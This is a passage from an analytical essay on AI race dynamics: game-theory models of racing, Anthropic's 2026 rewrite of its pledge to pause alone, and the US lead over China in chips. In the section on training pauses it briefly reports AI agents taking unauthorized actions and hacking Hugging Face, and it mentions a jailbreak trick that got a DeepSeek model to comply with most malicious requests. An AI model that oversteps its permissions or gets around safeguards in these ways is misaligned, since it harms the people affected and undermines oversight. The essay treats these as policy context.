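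Those racing labs would have no compute left for customers. They can ignore this because Gan's model leaves customer revenue out of what they try to maximise. Real labs pay for their chips with that revenue, so they would probably offset less of the added safety than the modelled labs do.

### Whether a winner controls what it built

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the first team to build a working AI gets the full prize. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) question whether this holds for countries racing to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They accept the assumption, made by those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this creates three dangers. An AI that could overpower any army could also overpower its makers if they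 lost control of it, and the extremely fast progress needed for such an advantage would leave less time to work out how to control the AI. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the advantage coming would have reason to attack the data centres first. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would hold enormous power over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with a country that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that its adversary will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If an agreement that both sides could verify brought that 20% chance below 10%, the same country would do better to hold back. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

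The conclusion depends on governments seeing the danger in roughly the same way. A government that put its own risk of losing control at 1% would keep building until an agreement brought the other risk below 1% too. Only part of the argument applies to companies. They don't expect their competitors to bomb them, but losing control of a model would hurt a company as much as it would a state.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the fact that many people are hurrying to build AI does not show that hurrying is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The event isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and their strategy is a mistake. She also imagines cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get one first, when nobody knows whether the horses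 hold treasure or soldiers. Whether developers have an incentive to race, and aren't just behaving as if they do, matters because people use the race to excuse the risks they impose on others and to explain why they don't try to coordinate.

Grace is right that speed alone proves nothing about incentives, but the argument doesn't show that there are none. Companies have some obvious incentives to race. Anthropic, for example, could struggle to meet its spending commitments if customers left for a better model. But a lab can be racing for next year's sales and be wrong to think it is also racing for superintelligence. The race for sales gives it no reason to accept a high risk of disaster.

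*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad losing control of AI has to be before racing stops making sense. It extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to two states that either race or pause. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a pausing state that wins never does. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C* for each state.

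In one case, two equally matched states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to 82%. Racing against a state that pauses is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), and pausing alongside it is worth 0.5. The two are equal when *C* is about 1.6. Against a state that races, racing and pausing are worth the same when *C* is about 8.9.

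| Cost of a catastrophe (*C*) | Best reply if the other pauses | Best reply if the other races | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | race | race | prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | pause | race | stag hunt |
| Above 8.9 | pause | pause | no race |

If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state is far ahead, with a 95% chance of winning, it would pause whatever *C* was. Its rival would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.9, because racing against a paused leader raises the rival's chance of winning from 5% to 18%.

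People who think AI could kill everyone would put *C* far above 8.9. But a company itself can't lose more than it owns, which is worth about as much as what it is racing to win. A high *C* therefore has to come from what its leaders and staff care about besides the company, or from governments.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe is. That result makes sense if a player can't prevent the disaster by holding back. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of finishing first and averting the danger. If that chance were zero, the catastrophe would be just as likely whether the state paused or raced, so its size wouldn't affect the choice. Developers who say "if we don't build it, someone else will" are assuming that they can't prevent the disaster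 by holding back, which is more plausible for the fifth-ranked lab than for the first.

### When developers can see and answer each other's moves

Armstrong and colleagues, like Roussel and colleagues, have each team choose its level of safety only once. Real labs release models every few weeks and can change course in between. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research.

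Suppose two evenly matched firms would see profits grow by 4% a year if they raced and by 2% if they went no faster than safety work allowed. Both would do better by holding back if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than 2% a year. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, as in a stag hunt, and when the risk is high enough, only restraint is stable. No government has to enforce restraint in this model, because each firm can see that its rival has slowed down and knows that the rival would respond if the firm sped up again.

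Openness therefore helps in this model, though it does harm when teams choose only once. If a firm can hide its newest AI models for a while before releasing them, it can build a larger lead before anyone reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Trust also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's July model, where a firm that stops can't restart. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, faster monitoring can backfire because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

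There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice added to a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe choices were about as common at 60% as at 90%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The opponent's last move mattered more. An unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, and players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

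The researchers had not planned these last two comparisons, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings and could not cause a shared disaster. Still, they mostly copied the other side, as people do in a stag hunt.

If labs also copy each other, one that slows down alone might lead others to slow down. Gan finds that this works only in part. When one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whoever wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. When one lab slows down a lot, the others do slow down, but by less, so its restraint removes much less risk than the same limit applied to all three. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the safer pace would not last, because each would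 gain by breaking it.

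## Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals were doing. It then narrowed the promise so that whether it applies depends on its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety described the change as part of a wider weakening of AI companies' safety commitments as the profits at stake grow.

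### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set the safeguards needed for models that posed a given degree of danger. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also reach ASL-3 if it completed half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

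Anthropic committed to test a model every three months, and also whenever its effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would need about six times more effective compute to go from the warning level to the actual danger level. With that gap, a model could not pass both levels between two tests.

If a model set off the warning, training could continue only if the security measures for the next level were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic had to pause and investigate. If the alarm was false, it would design better tests and resume training. If the alarm was real, it could not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would also lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Under a separate rule, Anthropic could not release an ASL-3 model until expert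 testers had tried hard to make it help cause a catastrophe and failed.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. When it measured how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' models as part of the existing danger, because the risk they posed did not make the same risk acceptable from Anthropic. It might loosen its rules because of another developer only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and would do so in consultation with governments.

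### What changed in the text

The exception for rivals had grown well before 2026. In a footnote to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from that May, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

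Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, went much further.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | A model nears a danger level and the safeguards aren't ready | A model in training matches one that needs stricter security than Anthropic has | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
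| What rivals' behaviour can change | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency | How strong Anthropic's safeguards must be | Whether Anthropic has to delay at all |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage plans and finances to support one | Warn people inside the company that one could happen | No requirement |

The commitments to delay in the February version cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish such a model and can't show it is safe. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make a convincing case for safety, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If even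 one of those competitors has weak safeguards, Anthropic has no duty to delay.

That last situation is the most likely one when several companies release models within weeks of each other. The duty to match careful rivals resembles the best strategy in a stag hunt, where slowing down is worthwhile if everyone else does it too. But if every lab adopted the same clause and none had strong safeguards yet, none would have to slow down.

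The new version also reversed the burden of proof. In 2025 Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a reckless rival. Since February 2026 it must delay only if it has good evidence about its lead or its rivals' safeguards, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell. It would then have to use its judgement.

Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April it added that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances, though its log of revisions notes that this had always been true (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of 8 July adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when nothing in the policy requires it. Outsiders can't check this statement of intent the way they could check a rule.

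Anthropic also revised the definition of "highly capable" in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is twice as fast as before, automated research is probably the cause, and progress seems likely to speed up further. This second test isn't met if AI does most of the research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are shrinking. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has found this hard to define. The difficulty is real, but Anthropic can rewrite the definition that determines when its remaining promises to delay apply.

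### What replaced the pause

The February policy replaces the general duty to pause with plans that Anthropic will carry out regardless of what others do and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans for existing dangers are fairly firm. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to protect its models from theft by well-resourced attackers, but says it can't guarantee this standard by itself.

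Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals that it publicly grades itself on. One goal is to keep complete records of its important AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must say so, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. For highly capable models, independent reviewers must publish their own assessment if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

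These are real improvements in openness. Readers of the old policy learned which level a model had reached, but much less about how Anthropic weighed the remaining danger. The reports can't stop a model by themselves, though. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the safety case is good enough. Critical reviewers can embarrass the company but can't veto the decision.

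### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was that tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and better models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but found it hard to persuade others to act on such evidence.

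Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

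Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem when it could have defined the later levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. The difficulty of the safeguards doesn't explain why it dropped the pause, because it had already warned in 2023 that complying might require research breakthroughs, and the pause was its answer to that problem. Its view of what a pause would achieve had changed. The February policy describes a scenario in which careful developers stop, careless ones carry on, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

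Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), an index entry for TIME's report on the change, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read an early draft. He told TIME that the company was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). If he is right, the promise became harder to keep because these methods were falling behind, which is also why it was needed.

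### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two closest rivals already had policies that took each other's behaviour into account. OpenAI reserved the right, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

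The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was less specific. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said the company's decision to adopt them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

On paper, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's new one, because OpenAI has to justify an exception, while Anthropic has to delay only if the evidence about its rivals meets a high standard. In practice the difference may be small, since each company judges for itself whether its conditions are met. After Anthropic's rewrite, the Center for AI Safety concluded that none of the three companies had a robust commitment against releasing models it considered highly dangerous. The other two also had little to relax in response, since neither had promised to ignore its competitors.

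### Amodei's case that slowing down was not feasible

A month before the rewrite, Amodei explained the thinking behind it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January. He argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so almost as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, he wrote, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody had a way to make them stop. Quartz summed up his thesis as saying that the rewards of AI are too tempting for anyone competing to build it to be trusted to slow it down.

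He did see room for a modest slowdown if the United States denied China advanced chips, which would give democracies some time to be careful. In a footnote about his company's experience with the Responsible Scaling Policy, he wrote that it was very easy to draw lines that seemed important in advance and looked silly later.

The argument about companies is stronger than the conclusion he drew from it. If rivals are only a few months behind, one lab's pause can't delay powerful AI by much longer than that. The pause would still have some value, because the lab's own models would be safer and others might follow. In Gan's model of three competing labs, when one slows down a lot, the other two slow down somewhat. The argument also leaves open an agreement among the labs, though it would have to include the important ones.

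Amodei also held different predictions to different standards. In the same essay, he criticised people who infer from general arguments about incentives that AI will inevitably turn against humanity, saying such clean-sounding stories often prove wrong. But his own case that nobody could coordinate a slowdown was also a general argument about incentives. By September he had changed his position and was calling for a slower pace.

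### Whether a leading lab can pull others upwards

If Anthropic can't usefully stop, its remaining argument for being at the frontier is that it makes other developers more careful. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He means that Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, shows that it is workable, and lets competition for staff, customers and good publicity push other companies to copy it. He doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

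His best example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers can have a similar effect. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business from large companies.

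The Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of the theory. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such documents. Anthropic counts this as a success, and its policy probably did help. But others mostly adopted the practice of writing and publishing a framework, which places little burden on a company. The promise to pause regardless of rivals, which could have been a heavy burden, did not spread, and Anthropic itself dropped it. Competition for staff and customers seems to work best at spreading precautions that are easy to adopt or that improve the product.

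The main objection to the Race to the Top is that a lab has to build very capable models to lead, and those models push other labs to move faster. Amodei accepts this, writing that the strategy works better when a lab is ahead but that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has surely made mistakes in handling the tension. He argues that Anthropic's record still vindicates the strategy, because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

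Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run the race to the top, and that this draws others into both races. He thinks this would be worthwhile only if the safety standards at the "top" were good enough, and he considers Anthropic's woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example without being first. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. He says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't.

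Amodei's admission weakens his case the most. If a lab in second place has most of the influence and speeds up AI development less, Anthropic should be willing to follow closely behind the leader. It could still argue that it needs frontier models to raise money and to study the newest dangers, but those are different arguments from the Race to the Top.

### Whether the old promise changed anything

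Anthropic never announced a pause in training under its 2023 promise. The promise could still have worked, because the threat of a pause should make a company finish its safeguards early enough to avoid one.

There is some evidence that the policy worked this way. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 it switched on ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its new model needed them, because its rules required it to treat a model as dangerous unless tests could show otherwise. Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable. It had estimated that the security standard alone would require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

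But when the rules became inconvenient, Anthropic tended to change them:

- In October 2024 it disclosed that one round of tests had been three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.
- In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.
- In May 2025, the month in which it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Its stated reason was that the main danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, and a few employees stealing one would add little.

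Each change had a defensible reason, and the early lapses were minor. Together, the changes and lapses suggest that a rule Anthropic's own board could amend was unlikely to force the company into a long pause.

Known cases of restraint don't tell us much about the promise either. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, before the policy existed, and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, after it had dropped the promise. Bloomberg reported that the company deliberated over whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safe to release. Anthropic launched that model in February 2025 with ASL-2 safeguards, so the thresholds led to a discussion but not to stricter safeguards.

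By early 2026 Anthropic's models were getting close to the policy's thresholds for AI research. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Reaching that threshold would not have forced a pause, because the required security was already in place. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had not yet defined. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after the Opus 4.6 assessment, before finding that any model had reached either threshold.

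Many people had taken the promise literally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the rewrite but says Anthropic was responsible for making it easy to get the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. One commenter replied that employees had explicitly told him it was bound in this way more than a dozen times, and had urged him to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives Anthropic credit for breaking the commitment openly, which he thinks is better than breaking it quietly later. Even so, outsiders now have reason to discount the next promise from Anthropic or a rival unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

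Anthropic's first publicly reported training pauses came after it dropped the promise. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the sandboxes, the closed-off systems in which models practise tasks. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In November Anthropic delayed a larger training run by at least six weeks. The companies chose these pauses and could end them at any time. The 2023 promise was meant for a harder case, in which the safeguards take a long time to build and rivals keep going. No leading lab has yet shown that it would wait in that case.

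## The US lead over China as a limit on slowing down

Even if every American lab agreed to slow down, Chinese developers could carry on. Amodei wrote that a slowdown within democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He argued that if American labs slowed down by more than this lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and endanger US national security.

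If Chinese labs reach each level of capability seven months after American labs do, the American labs can take up to seven months longer than planned to reach the next level without falling behind. Treating this lead as a limit on slowing down assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their present pace whatever the Americans did, and that it would be dangerous for them to arrive first. Critics dispute both assumptions.

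Amodei wants more time than the US lead over China seems to allow. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in May, Anthropic had estimated that the lead was "at least several months". Amodei therefore called for both a slower pace and measures against China, which he thought could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

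### How DeepSeek changed the debate

The worry that China would catch up became harder to dismiss on January 20, 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download R1, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests only four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost $5.6 million. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, a record for any company at the time.

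People drew opposite conclusions about export controls. DeepSeek had trained on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 American rules. Some took R1 as proof that a good lab could manage with restricted chips. Others pointed out that the H800 was still a powerful chip, and that the United States had banned its sale to China only in late 2023, too recently for the ban to have had much effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips, not a lack of money.

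Amodei took the second view and argued within days that R1 made export controls more important. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed how the United States should update the controls and how readily DeepSeek generated information about bioweapons. After R1, anyone who proposed that the United States slow down had to say what would happen if China did not.

### Estimates of the lead

The most common way to measure the lead is to take the best Chinese model and find when an American model first did as well on the same tests. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

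The measured size of the US lead depends on which tests are used. On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's best model trailed Anthropic's by three points in July 2026 but by 19 in late November, after the index had moved to harder tests. Those scores make it look unlikely that China will catch up with American developers before the end of the year, which Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had predicted it could do.

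The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government agency, found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's best model was behind the best American models on nearly every test, and furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, the agency also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. These differences are a better reason to worry about the lead than national prestige. If they persist and China overtakes the US, the most capable model in the world would have weaker safeguards.

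A third method estimates the lead from compute. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, as the scaling laws suggest, we can use his estimate to convert other compute ratios into months of lead. The rows on new compute use 2026 projections that Alexander takes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

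| Situation | US compute as a multiple of China's | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| MUFG's shares of world compute (75% and 15%) | 5 | 8–17 months |
| A study Anthropic cites, if the US tightens its controls | 11 | 12–25 months |
| New compute in 2026, no smuggling | 31 | 18–36 months |
| New compute in 2026, smuggling continues | 10 | 12–24 months |
| New compute in 2026, US sells China advanced chips | about 2 | 4–7 months |

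The second row is close to the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic believes the United States could secure by closing the gaps in its controls. The conversion is rough, and new chips affect the lead only gradually because labs keep using their old ones too.

The US lead over China looks longer when measured by compute than by test scores. One reason is that Chinese labs can copy methods and outputs from American models, so they need less compute to match what has already been achieved. They also rent American chips in other countries, which national compute totals can miss. Some of the difference may come from the tests, since a developer can train a model to do well on familiar tests without making it equally good at other work.

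Test scores also cover only models that outsiders can use. American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private. The lead that matters most for a slowdown is between the labs' internal models, and outsiders can't measure it well. A government that planned to use up a seven-month lead could find that the lead was actually four months or twelve.

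### Export controls on chips

Export controls are meant to lengthen the lead by limiting the compute available to Chinese labs. With fewer chips, a lab can train fewer large models, serve fewer customers and run fewer experiments to find better methods. Anthropic expects this disadvantage to grow as AI models do more of the research, because those models also need chips. Controls on chipmaking machines add to the shortage, because Chinese factories struggle to produce good chips in large numbers without ASML's most advanced equipment.

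The rules for Nvidia's chips have changed direction several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales of the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia offers the slower A800 and H800 instead. |
| October 2023 | The US bans those too. Nvidia designs the much weaker H20. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a rule that would cap chip sales to most countries. The Trump administration withdraws it in May, before companies have to comply. |
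| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales. |
| July–August 2025 | The US agrees to license the H20, and Nvidia agrees to hand over 15% of the revenue. |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government gets 25%. |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department puts this into a rule, with case-by-case review and a limit on volume. |

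The H200 has more than six times the H20's peak speed, so the last two steps greatly loosened the controls. Supporters of such sales want Chinese companies to stay dependent on American technology. Alexander replies that China will develop its own chips whether or not it can buy Nvidia's, and that every chip sold there is one an American company can't use.

Beijing has also restricted the trade. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in January 2026 its customs officers reportedly held up H200 shipments before the government approved some purchases. Chinese labs wanted the chips, but large imports could have taken customers from Huawei.

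The controls remained in dispute through 2026. Anthropic called for tighter ones in July, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Amodei urged the US government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

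Smuggling happens on a large scale. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Alexander, the agency that enforces the export controls has only about $50 million a year for this work. Chinese companies can also use restricted chips remotely, without smuggling them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. As of May, Anthropic said the controls didn't cover this, because American export law applies to the sale of a chip and not its use over the internet.

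### Whether controls slow China or spur its chip industry

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors more drive and more government support. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so it has a reason to oppose them.

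Anthropic has the opposite interest, because the controls hold back its competitors. Its best evidence comes from Chinese companies. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese labs name a shortage of compute as one of their main constraints and blame the controls for it. An executive at a Chinese cloud company said that access to American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference, and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient. Anthropic also points out that Beijing started its main chip industry programmes years before the controls, so the controls can't have caused them.

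But Anthropic treats either outcome as evidence for controls. If Chinese labs fall behind, the controls have worked, and if they keep up, they must have got around the controls or copied American models. That may well be true, but it makes the policy hard to test.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Chinese chipmakers need years to turn extra money and customers into competitive chips, whereas a lab without enough chips has to cancel experiments now. According to Alexander, China itself estimates that it will take ten years to catch up in chip production. If Amodei is right that the next three to five years matter most, a policy that hurts China now and helps it in the 2030s would be worthwhile. It would be much harder to justify for someone who expects AI to develop more slowly.

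### How followers catch up

Distillation is the method American labs complain about most. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Moonshot was among the accused labs and that distillation is fairly common in the industry. China's commerce ministry calls it a neutral technique and says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The two sides mostly disagree about whether the copying is legitimate, but either way, a follower that can learn from a finished model avoids much of the leader's work.

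When a developer releases a model's weights, labs that are behind can study the model directly, modify it and build their own models from it. The leading American labs keep the weights of their best models private. Most of the important open models come from China, where each release helps weaker Chinese labs catch up with the strongest.

Theft of a leading model could erase the US lead in a day. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. The thief would still need a lot of chips to run it for many users, but would avoid the whole cost of developing it. A lead of months is therefore worth little if the lab's security is poor.

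These routes make the lead harder to keep, but they also weaken the claim that a slowdown would hand it to China. If Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, slower American progress gives Chinese labs less to copy. Let *L* be the lead in months, and let *r* be the share of any American delay that also delays Chinese labs. A delay of *d* months then shortens the lead by only (1 − *r*)*d*, so the longest delay that doesn't lose the lead is

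$$d = \frac{L}{1-r}.$$

With a lead of seven months, American labs could slow down by seven months before Chinese labs caught up if Chinese progress were independent of theirs (*r* = 0), and by 14 months if half of the delay carried over to Chinese labs (*r* = 0.5). Nobody has measured *r*, and it would probably rise during a slowdown. At first, Chinese labs would still have seven months of American progress to copy. As they caught up, they would run out of better models to learn from and have to rely more on their own research, with less compute. A long slowdown would therefore probably use up most of the American lead well before it put China ahead.

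This is also a problem for Anthropic's position. The more Chinese labs depend on distillation, the longer American labs could slow down without being overtaken. But if Chinese labs would do nearly as well without it, cracking down on it would add little to the American lead.

### How much of the lead safety rules would use up

Alexander's essay responds to the claim that any safety regulation would help China win. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require published safety policies, whistleblower protection, tests for dangerous abilities, and reports to the government. He estimated that the tests alone would add about 0.1% to the cost of a large training run. People at AI labs suggested 1%, including staff, complexity and delay. He allowed another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits.

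By his estimate, a 2% cost would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold, which his own conversion puts at three to six days of lead. If he is wrong by a factor of ten and a rule costs 10%, the lead would shrink by 17 to 33 days. Ten such rules, each removing a tenth of the remaining advantage, would shorten it by five and a half to eleven months, which could be the entire lead. So he is right about the laws he examined, but small losses could still add up.

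Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, objects that a company can't separate safety work from its other work, and that new requirements add coordination, which slows each round of experiments. According to Strange Loop Canon, Alexander answered that his 1% figure already included delay. That figure is weak evidence because it came from informal conversations, but the objection doesn't give an alternative.

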